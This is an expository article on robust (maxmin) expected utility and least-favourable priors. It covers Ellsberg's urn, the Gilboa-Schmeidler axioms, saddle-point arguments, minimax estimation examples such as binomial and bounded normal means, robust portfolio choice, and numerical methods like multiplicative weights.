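# Least-favourable priors: when robust expected utility reduces to ordinary expected utility

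## Robust and ordinary expected utility

Expected utility is the standard theory of choice under risk. A person who follows it attaches a utility $U(x)$ to every possible outcome $x$ and a probability to every state of the world, and then picks the option with the highest average utility. If option $X$ pays $X(\omega)$ in state $\omega$, and $Q(\omega)$ is the probability of that state, the average is

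$$E_Q[U(X)] = \sum_{\omega} Q(\omega)\,U(X(\omega)).$$

If $U$ is increasing, the person prefers more to less. If $U$ is concave, meaning that it flattens out as amounts grow, the person dislikes risk. For example, with $U(x)=\sqrt{x}$, an even chance of 0 or 100 has an expected utility of 5, the same as a sure 25. The probabilities can come from known odds, as in roulette, or from the person's own judgement. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave axioms under which a person's choices determine a single probability measure of the second kind.

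Often nobody knows the probabilities well enough to settle on one measure. An investor may have a few decades of returns and several models that fit them about equally well. The robust approach keeps every measure that the decision maker takes seriously, collects them in a set of priors $\mathcal{Q}$, and values an option by its lowest expected utility over that set:

$$V(X) = \min_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} E_Q[U(X)].$$

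Economists call this maxmin expected utility, because the decision maker maximises a minimum. (If no member of the set attains the minimum, the greatest lower bound is used instead.) The rule is harder to work with than ordinary expected utility, because the worst measure must be found separately for each option. Sometimes, though, the best option under the robust rule also maximises ordinary expected utility under one particular member of $\mathcal{Q}$, the least-favourable one, so the robust problem reduces to a standard one.

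### Ellsberg's urn

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) presents the best-known case against a single probability. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays 100 dollars. The probability of black, $\lambda$, can lie anywhere between 0 and 2/3. Winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0.

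| Bet on | Expected utility | Lowest value over the set |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | λ | 0 |
| red or yellow | 1 − λ | 1/3 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer the bet on red to the bet on black, and also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single probability measure explains both choices, whatever the size of the prize. The first choice requires red to be more probable than black, and the second requires the opposite, because yellow adds the same amount to both sides. The robust rule produces both preferences, with values of 1/3 against 0 in the first choice and 2/3 against 1/3 in the second.

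Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He asked colleagues and seminar audiences, including Savage, about the bets, and a number of them kept to their choices after seeing that they conflicted with Savage's axioms. Laboratory studies from the 1960s onwards found the same pattern. A smaller group makes the opposite choices, preferring black to red and "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". The robust rule cannot explain their choices either, because it assumes that people dislike not knowing the odds.

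The robust rule values the bet on black as if the urn held no black balls when the set contains every conceivable measure, but it can be less pessimistic with a smaller set. Ellsberg himself made a milder proposal, that people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimate implies. He modelled this as a weighted average of an option's expected utility under the best estimate and its lowest expected utility, which is equivalent to applying the robust rule to a smaller set. With a best estimate of 1/3 for black and equal weights, $\lambda$ ranges only from 1/6 to 1/2. The bet on black is then worth 1/6 and "red or yellow" is worth 1/2, so both of the usual preferences still hold.

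### The axioms behind the rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, worked out exactly which preferences the robust rule describes. Their options, which they call acts, assign to each state a lottery with known odds. This makes it possible to mix two options state by state, in effect by tossing a coin to decide which of them applies. In the version that Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989, the theorem covers preferences $\succsim$ that satisfy five axioms. Such preferences are exactly those for which there are a utility function $u$ and a non-empty, closed, convex set $C$ of probability measures with

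$$f \succsim g \iff \min_{P\in C}\int u(f)\,dP \;\ge\; \min_{P\in C}\int u(g)\,dP .$$

The utility function is unique up to its zero point and unit. The set $C$ is unique too, provided the person is not indifferent between all options. Three of the axioms are common to most theories of choice: the ranking is complete and transitive, it is continuous, and an option at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The theory differs from ordinary expected utility in the remaining two axioms, uncertainty aversion and certainty independence.

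*Uncertainty aversion* requires that if a person is indifferent between two options, any mixture of them is at least as good as either. *Robust preferences and robust portfolio choice* (Föllmer, Schied and Weber, 2007) illustrates this with two states of unknown probability. One option pays 1,000 in state 0 and nothing in state 1, and the other does the reverse. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives an even chance of 1,000 whichever state occurs, so the unknown probability no longer matters. Someone who is indifferent between the two options and dislikes uncertain odds should find the coin toss at least as good as either.

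*Certainty independence* requires that a person who prefers $f$ to $g$ still does so after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a lottery that is the same in every state. Ordinary expected utility requires this for mixtures with any third option, which rules out hedging. In another example with two states, 0 and 1, the probability of state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.7. Option $X$ yields utility 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, and option $Y$ yields the reverse. $X$ is better, with a robust value of 0.4 against 0.3 for $Y$. If each is mixed half and half with $X$, the value of $X$ stays at 0.4, but the mixture of $Y$ and $X$ yields 0.5 in both states. The preference reverses because $X$ insures against the state in which $Y$ does badly. A lottery that is the same in every state cannot provide such insurance, so requiring independence for these lotteries does not rule out hedging.

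If $C$ is the family of distributions that might have generated the data, the same formula is the minimax criterion that Abraham Wald proposed for statistics in 1950. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that their axioms imply this criterion.

### When can one measure stand in for the set?

Different options usually have different worst-case measures. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on black does worst when there are no black balls ($\lambda=0$), and a bet on "red or yellow" does worst when there are no yellow ones ($\lambda=2/3$), so no composition of the urn is the worst for both.

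No single measure can reproduce the whole robust ranking unless $C$ contains only one measure, in which case there is no uncertainty about the probabilities. If expected utility under some measure $P$ ordered every pair of acts as the robust rule does, then $\{P\}$ would represent the same preferences as $C$. Since the representing set is unique, $C$ would equal $\{P\}$.

So any useful reduction has to ask for less. It can ask for agreement about the best choice from a given menu, and leave the rest of the ranking alone. Given a utility function $U$, a set of priors $\mathcal{Q}$ and a menu $\mathcal{X}$ of available options, when is there a measure $Q_0$ in $\mathcal{Q}$ such that

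$$\max_{X\in\mathcal{X}}\ \min_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} E_Q[U(X)] \;=\; \max_{X\in\mathcal{X}} E_{Q_0}[U(X)],$$

with the same options attaining the maximum on both sides? The left side can never exceed the right, because an option's lowest expected utility is at most its expected utility under $Q_0$. Equality therefore requires a measure under which the best attainable expected utility is as low as possible. Such a measure is a problem-specific least-favourable prior.

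The answer depends heavily on the menu, as the urn already shows:

- If the menu is red or black, the robust choice is red, with value 1/3. Any measure with $\lambda<1/3$ gives the same choice and value.
- If the menu is "red or yellow" against "black or yellow", the robust choice is "black or yellow", with value 2/3. Matching it requires $\lambda>1/3$. (At exactly 1/3 the values agree for both menus, but the ordinary maximiser is indifferent where the robust one is not.)
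- If the menu is black or yellow, each bet has robust value 0, while under every measure the better of the two is worth at least 1/3. No measure matches even the value. Adding a coin toss between the bets, which is worth 1/3 whatever the urn contains, repairs the value but not quite the choice. At $\lambda=1/3$ both rules reach 1/3, and the toss is among the ordinary maximiser's best options, but so are the two plain bets, which the robust rule ranks strictly below it.

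Adding mixtures helps well beyond this example, because a minimax theorem can then give a saddle point, which is an option and a measure that are best replies to each other. But this measure is specific to one utility function and one menu. A stronger requirement is a universal measure, which gives the right choice for every utility function at once. To say when one exists, we need a way to compare distributions independently of the utility function.

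### First- and second-order stochastic dominance

A random amount $X$ first-order dominates $Y$ if $E[\varphi(X)] \ge E[\varphi(Y)]$ for every increasing function $\varphi$ for which both expectations are defined. Equivalently, at every threshold $t$, $X$ is no more likely than $Y$ to be $t$ or less (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2018, *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*).

For example, let $X$ pay 0, 10 or 20 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and let $Y$ pay the same amounts with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The chance of getting nothing is 0.2 for $X$ and 0.3 for $Y$, and the chance of getting 10 or less is 0.5 for $X$ and 0.7 for $Y$. So $X$ dominates $Y$, and everyone who prefers more money to less will prefer $X$, whatever their attitude to risk.

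Second-order dominance restricts the comparison to increasing, concave utility functions, which describe people who are risk-averse or risk-neutral. A sure 10 second-order dominates an even chance of 0 or 20, because the means are equal and spreading an amount around its mean never helps someone with a concave utility. With $U(x)=\sqrt{x}$, the sure 10 gives an expected utility of about 3.16 and the gamble about 2.24. There is no first-order dominance, since a risk lover with $U(x)=x^2$ gets 200 from the gamble and 100 from the sure amount.

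Every first-order ranking is also a second-order ranking, because second-order dominance requires agreement among fewer utility functions. Many pairs have neither ranking. If the 20 in the gamble is replaced by 30, a person with the square-root utility still prefers the sure 10 (3.16 against 2.74), but a person who cares only about the mean prefers the gamble (15 against 10). Second-order dominance covers both of these utilities, so it cannot rank the gamble against the sure 10.

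These definitions are usually used to compare two payoffs under one probability measure, but for robust choice it is more useful to compare two measures for one payoff. Suppose a payoff is 0 in a bad state, 10 in a middling one and 20 in a good one, and the two lists of probabilities above are different views of how likely the states are. Then (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) is the worse measure for this payoff, because it gives a lower expected utility than (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) for every increasing utility function $U$.

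### Choosing under a budget

The main theorems about universal measures concern a particular kind of menu: everything that an investor can afford. To see how such a menu works, take a market with the same three states and an interest rate of zero. The state price of a state is the cost today of a claim that pays 1 if that state occurs and nothing otherwise. Let the state prices be 0.5 for the bad state, 0.3 for the middling one and 0.2 for the good one. They sum to 1, because holding all three claims guarantees a payment of 1. A payoff of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ in the three states then costs

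$$0.5\,x_1 + 0.3\,x_2 + 0.2\,x_3,$$

which has the form of an expectation. The measure with these weights is the pricing measure, $P^*$. It is not anyone's belief: the bad state may be expensive simply because many people want insurance against it. What makes such a measure available is the absence of arbitrage, that is, of riskless profit at no cost, which Dybvig and Ross (2003), in *Arbitrage, State Prices and Portfolio Theory*, describe as equivalent to the existence of a positive linear pricing rule.

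An investor with 100 to spend can buy any payoff $X\ge 0$ with $E_{P^*}[X]\le 100$, for instance 100 in every state, or 80, 100 and 150 in the three states. This assumes a complete market, in which every payoff is for sale at its price under $P^*$. If the investor could trade only cash and a share that costs 100 and pays 60, 100 or 200, most payoffs would be unavailable. Prices would also no longer determine a single pricing measure, since the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.44, 0.16) both value the share at 100.

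The theorems are stated for a complete market partly because it lets the investor move money freely between states at market prices. More importantly, an ordinary investor in such a market who believes $Q$ and has a strictly concave utility buys less in states that are expensive relative to their probability. The price ratio, $P^*(\omega)/Q(\omega)$, therefore determines the order of the optimal payoffs across states, and the utility function affects only how far apart they are. Because all of these investors share this order, a single measure can be the worst for all of them, namely a measure in the set under which the price ratio is stochastically largest. *Optimal investments for robust utility functionals in complete market models* (Schied, 2003) proves that when the set contains such a measure $Q_0$ (with the same impossible events as $P^*$), the robust problem is equivalent to the ordinary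 problem under $Q_0$. As Föllmer and colleagues stress, $Q_0$ then depends on neither the investor's wealth nor the utility function.

The three-state market is enough to illustrate such a reduction. Let the set of priors consist of a cautious prior, a hopeful prior and all mixtures of the two.

| State | State price | Cautious prior | Hopeful prior | Payoff bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 60 |
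| middling | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 133.3 |
| good | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 150 |

The last column shows the purchases of an ordinary investor who has logarithmic utility and believes the cautious prior. With this utility, the best plan is to divide the budget in proportion to the probabilities, so the investor spends 30, 40 and 30 on the three states. The resulting payoff rises from the bad state to the good one, and the cautious prior gives any such payoff its lowest expected utility in the set. The payoff's robust value is therefore its expected utility under the cautious prior, equivalent to a sure 108.7. No other affordable payoff has a higher expected utility under that prior, and a payoff's robust value cannot exceed its expected utility under any prior in the set, so the robust investor makes the same purchases.

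The two investors can still disagree away from the optimum. A payoff of 150 in the bad state and 50 in each of the others is worth a sure 69.5 to the ordinary investor with the cautious prior. It is worth only 62.3 to the robust investor, because the worst case is now the hopeful prior, which makes the bad state less likely. The robust investor would therefore accept a sure 65 in place of this payoff, while the ordinary investor would refuse.

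## How a minimax theorem gives a least-favourable prior for one problem

Statisticians studied the robust rule decades before Gilboa and Schmeidler gave it axioms. In a 1939 paper, Abraham Wald pointed out that the two main problems of statistics at the time, testing hypotheses and estimating unknown quantities, are special cases of a single decision problem. According to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*, the paper also defined loss functions, prior distributions, Bayes rules and minimax rules.

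In Wald's framework, an unknown parameter $\theta$ determines how likely each possible set of data is. A decision rule $d$ fixes in advance which action to take after each set of data, for instance which estimate to report. The loss is the cost of an action when $\theta$ is the true value, and the risk $R(\theta,d)$ is the rule's average loss over all the data that $\theta$ could produce. Given a prior $\pi$, which is a probability distribution for $\theta$, the average risk is

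$$r(\pi,d)=\int R(\theta,d)\,d\pi(\theta).$$

The Bayes rule for $\pi$ minimises this average. A minimax rule minimises the highest risk over all values of $\theta$.

Chamberlain (2000), in *Econometric Applications of Maxmin Expected Utility*, sets out the link with robust expected utility. The decision rules are the options, a prior together with a model of the data makes up one probability measure, and risk is expected utility with the sign reversed. The Bayes rule is then the choice of an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, and the minimax rule is the choice of a robust one whose set contains every prior. (The highest average risk over all priors equals the highest risk at a single $\theta$, because an average cannot exceed its largest term and a prior may put all its weight on one value.)

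### The saddle-point argument

No option can guarantee more than the best expected utility attainable under any single measure in the set, so

$$\max_X\min_Q E_Q[U(X)]\;\le\;\min_Q\max_X E_Q[U(X)].$$

The left side is the lower value of the problem and the right side is the upper value. A saddle point makes them equal. It is a pair $(X_0,Q_0)$ such that, for every available $X$ and every $Q$ in the set,

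$$E_{Q_0}[U(X)]\;\le\;E_{Q_0}[U(X_0)]\;\le\;E_{Q}[U(X_0)].$$

Write $v$ for the middle term. The rest follows in five steps.

1. By the left inequality, no option beats $X_0$ under $Q_0$. So $X_0$ is the Bayes choice for $Q_0$.
2. By the right inequality, no measure in the set gives $X_0$ less than $v$. So $X_0$ guarantees exactly $v$, and $Q_0$ is its worst-case measure.
3. Any other option $X$ guarantees at most $E_{Q_0}[U(X)]$, which is at most $v$. So $X_0$ is also the robust choice, and the lower value is $v$.
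4. Under any other measure $Q$, the decision maker could still pick $X_0$ and expect at least $v$. The best attainable expected utility is therefore at least $v$ under every $Q$, and exactly $v$ under $Q_0$. So $Q_0$ is least favourable.
5. Step 4 also shows that the upper value is $v$, the same as the lower value.

The argument can be reversed. Suppose the lower and upper values both equal $v$, some option $X_0$ attains the lower value, and some measure $Q_0$ attains the upper one. Then $E_{Q_0}[U(X_0)]$ is at least $v$, because $X_0$ has expected utility of at least $v$ under every measure in the set, and at most $v$, because no option has higher expected utility than $v$ under $Q_0$. So $X_0$ and $Q_0$ form a saddle point. This holds for any such pair, so every robust choice is an ordinary optimum under every least-favourable prior.

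*Minimax estimation* (Hoff, 2013) states this for statistical problems as a test that needs only one rule and one prior. If the average risk of the Bayes rule for $\pi$ equals that rule's maximum risk, then the rule is minimax and $\pi$ is least favourable. The average can equal the maximum only if $\pi$ puts all its weight on values of $\theta$ where the risk is highest. The easiest way to pass the test is to find a Bayes rule with the same risk at every $\theta$.

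### Sixteen trials

Suppose a researcher observes 16 independent trials, each with the same unknown probability $\theta$ of success, and must estimate $\theta$ under squared-error loss. After $k$ successes, the obvious estimate is the sample proportion, $k/16$. Its risk is $\theta(1-\theta)/16$, which has a maximum of $1/64$, or about 0.0156, at $\theta=1/2$.

Middle values of $\theta$ are the hardest to estimate, so a prior that favours them is a natural candidate. The Beta$(a,a)$ distribution, with density proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{a-1}$, does this when $a$ exceeds 1. Its Bayes estimate is $(k+a)/(16+2a)$, as if the researcher had also seen $a$ extra successes and $a$ extra failures. Adding the variance of this estimate to its squared bias gives the risk:

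$$\frac{16\,\theta(1-\theta)+a^2(1-2\theta)^2}{(16+2a)^2}=\frac{a^2+(16-4a^2)\,\theta(1-\theta)}{(16+2a)^2}.$$

At $a=2$ the coefficient of $\theta(1-\theta)$ is zero. The estimate is then $(k+2)/20$ and its risk is $4/400=0.01$ for every $\theta$. So Beta(2,2) is a least-favourable prior, and no estimator has a maximum risk below 0.01.

| Estimate after $k$ successes | Risk at θ = 0 | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.5 | Maximum |
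|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k/16$ (sample proportion) | 0 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| $(k+1)/18$ (uniform prior) | 0.0031 | 0.0064 | 0.0090 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| $(k+2)/20$ (minimax) | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

The minimax estimate has lower risk than the sample proportion only if $\theta$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. This advantage shrinks with more data. For $n$ trials the same calculation gives $a=\sqrt n/2$, and at $n=10{,}000$ the maximum risk is only 2% lower than that of the sample proportion, and the minimax estimate is better only if $\theta$ lies between about 0.43 and 0.57. Someone who expects a rare event, with $\theta$ near 0.05, would do better with the sample proportion at any of these sample sizes.

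The prior also depends on the details of the problem in a way that a belief about $\theta$ would not. With 100 trials instead of 16 it is Beta(5,5), although nobody has learned anything more about $\theta$. Hoff notes that if the loss is the squared error divided by $\theta(1-\theta)$, which penalises errors more heavily when $\theta$ is near 0 or 1, the sample proportion itself becomes minimax and the uniform prior, Beta(1,1), is least favourable. The prior therefore changes with the utility function, a dependence that a universal measure removes. Even for a fixed loss the prior need not be unique. The Bayes estimates from 16 trials depend only on the first 17 moments of the prior, so any other prior with the same 17 moments would also be least favourable.

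A least-favourable prior can also look very strange. Suppose a researcher compares two groups of 8 patients and wants to estimate the difference between their success rates. If $j$ patients recover in the control group and $k$ in the treated group, the minimax estimate, from Hoff's general formula, is $(k-j)/10$, whereas the observed difference in proportions is $(k-j)/8$. The risk of the minimax estimate depends on the sum $s$ of the two success rates, as $0.08\,(s-s^2/2)$, and peaks at 0.04 when $s=1$. The least-favourable prior therefore puts all its weight on pairs of rates that sum to 1, with a Beta(2,2) distribution for one of them. No doctor would believe that the two rates must sum to 1, but the estimate, which is the observed difference shrunk by a fifth, is sensible.

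### Restricting the priors

Wald's criterion admits every prior, including one that puts all its probability on a value the researcher considers absurd. The usual remedy is Γ-minimax, which applies the same rule to a smaller set of priors, Γ. *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) places Γ-minimax between the Bayesian approach, where Γ has one member, and the minimax approach, where Γ contains every prior. Chamberlain traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1952 that a minimax solution is reasonable if the set contains only reasonable subjective distributions.

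The saddle-point argument carries over unchanged because it doesn't require Γ to contain every prior. *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge* (2020) gives the corresponding test: $d_0$ is Γ-minimax if it is a Bayes rule for some $\pi_0$ in Γ and no prior in Γ gives it a higher average risk than $\pi_0$ does.

In the problem with 16 trials, let Γ contain every prior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. Γ includes Beta(12,12), whose Bayes estimate is $(k+12)/40$. The risk of this estimate is a quadratic function of $\theta$, so its average depends only on the prior's mean and variance. All priors in Γ share these, so the average risk is 0.006 under each of them. Beta(12,12) therefore meets the test and is least favourable within Γ. The restriction improves the guarantee from 0.01 to 0.006, but the new guarantee covers only the priors in Γ.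 If $\theta$ is close to 0 or 1, the estimate $(k+12)/40$ has a risk of about 0.09, nine times that of the unrestricted minimax estimate.

A set of distributions can also describe the outcome itself, with no data to observe first. Suppose a forecaster must announce probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* shows that when this game has a saddle point, the least-favourable distribution is the one in the set with the highest entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability. The robust forecast is that same distribution. For example, if the chance of rain lies between 0.6 and 0.9, the least-favourable chance is 0.6, the value closest to 0.5. The forecaster should announce 0.6, because the expected loss of that forecast is lower if the chance of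 rain is higher.

### A normal mean in a known interval

Estimating a bounded normal mean is a standard test problem. A single measurement $y$ has a normal distribution with unknown mean $\theta$ and variance 1, and the researcher knows that $\theta$ lies between $-m$ and $m$. The loss is again squared error. Casella and Strawderman (1981), in *Estimating a Bounded Normal Mean*, proved that if the interval is at most roughly two standard deviations wide, the least-favourable prior puts probability 1/2 on each endpoint.

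Under that prior the only question is which endpoint is the true one. The measurement multiplies the odds of $m$ against $-m$ by $e^{2my}$, and the average of the two endpoints, weighted by the resulting probabilities, is

$$d(y)=m\tanh(my).$$

This estimate rises smoothly from $-m$ to $m$ as $y$ increases. For $m=1$ its risk is about 0.45 at the endpoints and 0.39 at $\theta=0$, so the prior puts all its probability where the risk is highest, as the saddle-point test requires. Using $y$ itself as the estimate has a risk of 1, and the best estimate of the form $cy$, with $c$ constant, has a maximum risk of 0.5.

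As $m$ grows, the risk at the centre rises to equal the risk at the endpoints. *Comparisons of the Performances of Estimators of a Bounded Normal Mean* (Dou and van Eeden, 2009) reports that this happens at $m\approx1.0567$. Beyond that value the two-point prior is no longer least favourable, because an opponent could do more damage by moving some weight to the centre. Casella and Strawderman found that, for $m$ between 1.4 and 1.6, a prior on the three points $-m$, 0 and $m$ is least favourable, with a weight of about 0.34 on 0 when $m=1.5$.

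Montiel Olea and Zubova (2026), in *Approximate Minimax Estimation of a Bounded Normal Mean via Stochastic Mirror Ascent*, recall that for every $m$ the least-favourable prior is unique and has finitely many points, all with the same risk. The number of points is finite because the risk is an analytic function of $\theta$, so any small piece of the risk curve determines the whole. Unless it is constant, such a curve reaches its maximum at only finitely many points of a bounded interval, and a least-favourable prior can put weight only on those points. Beyond the short intervals that Casella and Strawderman covered, though, the positions and weights of the points have to be computed numerically.

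### When a saddle point exists

The priors in these examples were guessed and then checked. A minimax theorem guarantees that a saddle point exists, or at least that the lower and upper values are equal. In the simplest version, $\mathcal{Q}$ consists of finitely many measures $Q_1,\dots,Q_J$ and all their mixtures, and the proof is geometric.

Each option produces a list of $J$ expected utilities, one for each measure. If the decision maker can mix options, the attainable lists form a convex set. Let $v$ be the highest guarantee. No attainable list has all its entries above $v$, so the attainable set does not meet the set of lists whose entries all exceed $v$. Both sets are convex, and a flat surface therefore separates them. The surface has the form $w_1u_1+\dots+w_Ju_J=c$. None of the weights can be negative, since one could otherwise cross the surface by raising the corresponding entry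 far enough, and dividing by their sum turns them into probabilities. Every attainable list then satisfies

$$w_1u_1+\dots+w_Ju_J\le v.$$

In other words, no option has an expected utility above $v$ under the mixture $w_1Q_1+\dots+w_JQ_J$, which is the least-favourable prior. Chamberlain takes this theorem from a 1954 book by David Blackwell and M. A. Girshick. The theorem requires the attainable set to be convex and bounded. If the set is also closed, some option attains the highest guarantee.

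A bet on a coin illustrates the role of convexity. The chance of heads lies in $[0.3,0.7]$, and a correct bet on heads or tails has utility 1 and a wrong one 0. Each bet alone guarantees an expected utility of only 0.3, but choosing between them at random with equal probability guarantees 0.5. This is also the lowest expected utility that the better of the two bets can have, so randomising closes the gap between the two values, as it does for the bets on black and yellow in Ellsberg's urn. Investors do not need to randomise, because they can average the payoffs. If utility is concave, a payoff of half $X$ and half $Y$ is at least as good in every state as choosing $X$ or $Y$ with equal probability.

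Now suppose that only two chances of heads are possible, 0.3 and 0.7. Randomising still guarantees 0.5, but under either chance the better plain bet is worth 0.7, so neither measure is a least-favourable prior. Their even mixture, which gives heads a chance of 0.5, is least favourable. Adding mixtures to a set supplies candidates for the least-favourable prior without changing the robust value of any option, because expected utility under a mixture is an average of the expected utilities under its parts.

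With infinitely many states or measures, convexity is not enough. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2022), in *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis*, repeat a counterexample from Thomas Ferguson's 1967 textbook. The state is a whole number, and the decision maker also names a whole number. The utility is 1 if the decision maker's number is larger, 0 if the two are equal and −1 if it is smaller. However the decision maker randomises, some state is almost certain to be larger, so the guarantee is −1. Under any prior, a large enough number is almost certain to exceed the state, so the decision maker can bring expected utility as close to 1 as desired. Every prior is therefore literally least favourable, but none helps the decision maker find a robust choice.

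The set of states in this contest is not compact, because the numbers increase without reaching a limit. If an infinite state is added against which every number loses, the prior that assigns probability one to this state gives every option an expected utility of −1, and the two values agree. Compactness makes them agree here only because the utility is continuous: for any fixed choice, the utility at the infinite state is the limit of the utilities at larger and larger numbers. If every number won against the infinite state instead, the utility would jump there and the two values would again differ. Duanmu and colleagues prove that the values always agree when the parameter space is compact and the risk functions are upper semicontinuous, so that the risk at a limit point is never below the limit of the risks near it. They also show that, when the risk is bounded, neither condition is needed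 if finitely additive priors are allowed. Such a prior can assign probability zero to every finite set of numbers and still assign probability one to the set of all numbers.

Without compactness, the two values may be equal even though no prior attains the upper one. If the normal mean can be any real number, the measurement $y$ is minimax with a risk of 1. A normal prior with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$ has a Bayes risk of $\tau^2/(1+\tau^2)$, which is 0.9 for $\tau^2=9$ and 0.99 for $\tau^2=99$. The Bayes risk approaches 1 as $\tau^2$ grows, but no prior of any kind reaches it. Hoff calls such a sequence of priors least favourable. The sequence is enough to prove that $y$ is minimax, but no single prior turns the robust problem into an ordinary one.

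### Ties under the least-favourable prior

A least-favourable prior may not identify the robust choice, as the ties in Ellsberg's urn showed. Under the coin's least-favourable chance of heads, 0.5, betting on heads is as good as the fair randomisation, but it guarantees only 0.3 instead of 0.5. A decision maker who computed this prior and then picked any bet that is optimal under it could end up with the worst guarantee available.

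A small numerical error makes matters worse. Suppose an algorithm returns 0.499 as the least-favourable chance of heads. The best attainable expected utility under that chance is 0.501, so the prior is almost least favourable. But betting on tails is now the only optimal choice, and it guarantees an expected utility of just 0.3.

Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, found the same failure in a policy problem. A policy maker has an estimate from a trial, with a standard error of 1, and must decide what share of another population to treat. The effect in that population may differ from the trial effect by up to 3. The loss is regret, the shortfall from the best decision possible with full knowledge. Under the exact least-favourable prior, the trial effect is 0 and the effect in the other population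 is 3 or −3 with equal probability. The trial then carries no information, and every decision rule has an average regret of 1.5.

The minimax regret is also 1.5. One rule that achieves it gradually raises the treated share from 0 to 1 as the estimate goes from about −3 to 3. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues computed an approximate least-favourable prior whose Bayes regret was 1.451, well within their tolerance of 0.15. Its Bayes rule treats everyone if the estimate is positive and no one otherwise, and its maximum regret is 1.744. This result is relevant to the common practice in econometrics of computing an approximate prior and reporting its Bayes rule.

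Ties under $Q_0$ cannot occur if the menu is convex and the utility function is strictly concave, because the average of two different optimal payoffs would be strictly better than either. Every robust choice is optimal under $Q_0$, so a robust choice, if there is one, must be the only optimal payoff. In the coin example, suppose the bettor divides one unit of money between heads and tails and keeps whatever is on the winning side, with utility $\sqrt{x}$. When the chance of heads is 0.5, the even split is the only optimum. It guarantees a utility of 0.707 whatever the chance of heads. With $U(x)=x$, every split would be optimal at a chance of 0.5.

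The argument covers only the states to which $Q_0$ assigns positive probability. Two payoffs that differ only in other states are equally good under $Q_0$, although those states may be likely under another measure in the set. Schied's theorem avoids this by requiring $Q_0$ to assign zero probability to the same events as the pricing measure.

Squared error has the same effect in estimation. It is strictly convex in the estimate, so each prior in the binomial and normal examples has a single Bayes estimate. For the bounded normal mean, Montiel Olea and Zubova prove that as their computed priors approach the least-favourable one, the Bayes estimates approach the minimax estimate and their maximum risk approaches the minimax risk.

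### Computing the prior and checking the answer

The oldest way to find a least-favourable prior is to search for a Bayes rule with constant risk. This works well when a convenient family of priors is available, but it fails in most applied problems, because either no such rule exists or the formulas are too hard to derive.

Chamberlain searches for the least-favourable prior by optimising over weights. For a finite list of measures, the best attainable expected utility under a mixture is a function of the mixture's weights. This function is the maximum of many linear functions, one for each option, so it is convex. Convex functions are comparatively easy to minimise because any local minimum is also a global one. Chamberlain used a standard quadratic-programming routine on a model of panel data, in which the same individuals appear in several periods. If there are finitely many states and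 actions, a linear programme gives the exact answer. For a continuous parameter, the usual approach is to replace the interval with a fine grid, as *Adapting to Misspecification* (2023) does for the bounded normal mean.

A least-favourable prior is easier to find when the number of points in it is known in advance. *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs* (2025) studies how to choose the best of $J$ treatments after a trial, and proves that some least-favourable prior has exactly $J$ points, one for each treatment. The search then involves only the positions and weights of those points. When the number is finite but unknown, an algorithm that Peter Kempthorne published in 1987 moves the existing points and adds new ones. Each round can stop at a local optimum that is not global, because the problem is not convex when the points can move.

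Other methods simulate the game. In fictitious play, each side repeatedly chooses its best reply to the average of the other side's past choices. This method performed well in the examples where Aradillas Fernández and colleagues compared it with their own, but it converges very slowly in some games.

Their own method is multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge. To find a least-favourable prior on $I$ candidate values of $\theta$, it starts with equal weights and repeats three steps:

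1. Find the Bayes rule for the current weights.
2. Compute the risk of that rule at each candidate value.
3. Multiply each weight by $e^{\eta\times\text{risk}}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.

Weight therefore moves towards the values where the current rule does badly. The average of all the weights along the way is the approximate prior. If the risk never exceeds $M$, then with $\eta=\varepsilon/M^2$ it is enough to run

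$$T=\left\lceil \frac{2M^2\ln I}{\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil$$

rounds to come within $\varepsilon$ of the true value. The number of candidates enters only through its logarithm, so a fine grid adds few rounds, but halving the error takes four times as many. The method also avoids the trap of ties. Choosing at random among the Bayes rules from all $T$ rounds, with equal probability, is guaranteed to be within $\varepsilon$ of minimax, even where the Bayes rule for the final prior is not.

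The method can also put the weights on decision rules, lowering a rule's weight where it does badly. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues did this for the policy problem with 501 simple rules, each of which treats everyone if the estimate exceeds some threshold. After 9,974 rounds, which took about four minutes, the resulting random mixture of rules had a maximum regret of 1.500158; the exact value is 1.5. They also solved a Γ-minimax version, which fixes the prior for the trial effect and leaves only the effect in the other population open. The computed value was 1.458381, and the exact value is 35/24, or about 1.458333.

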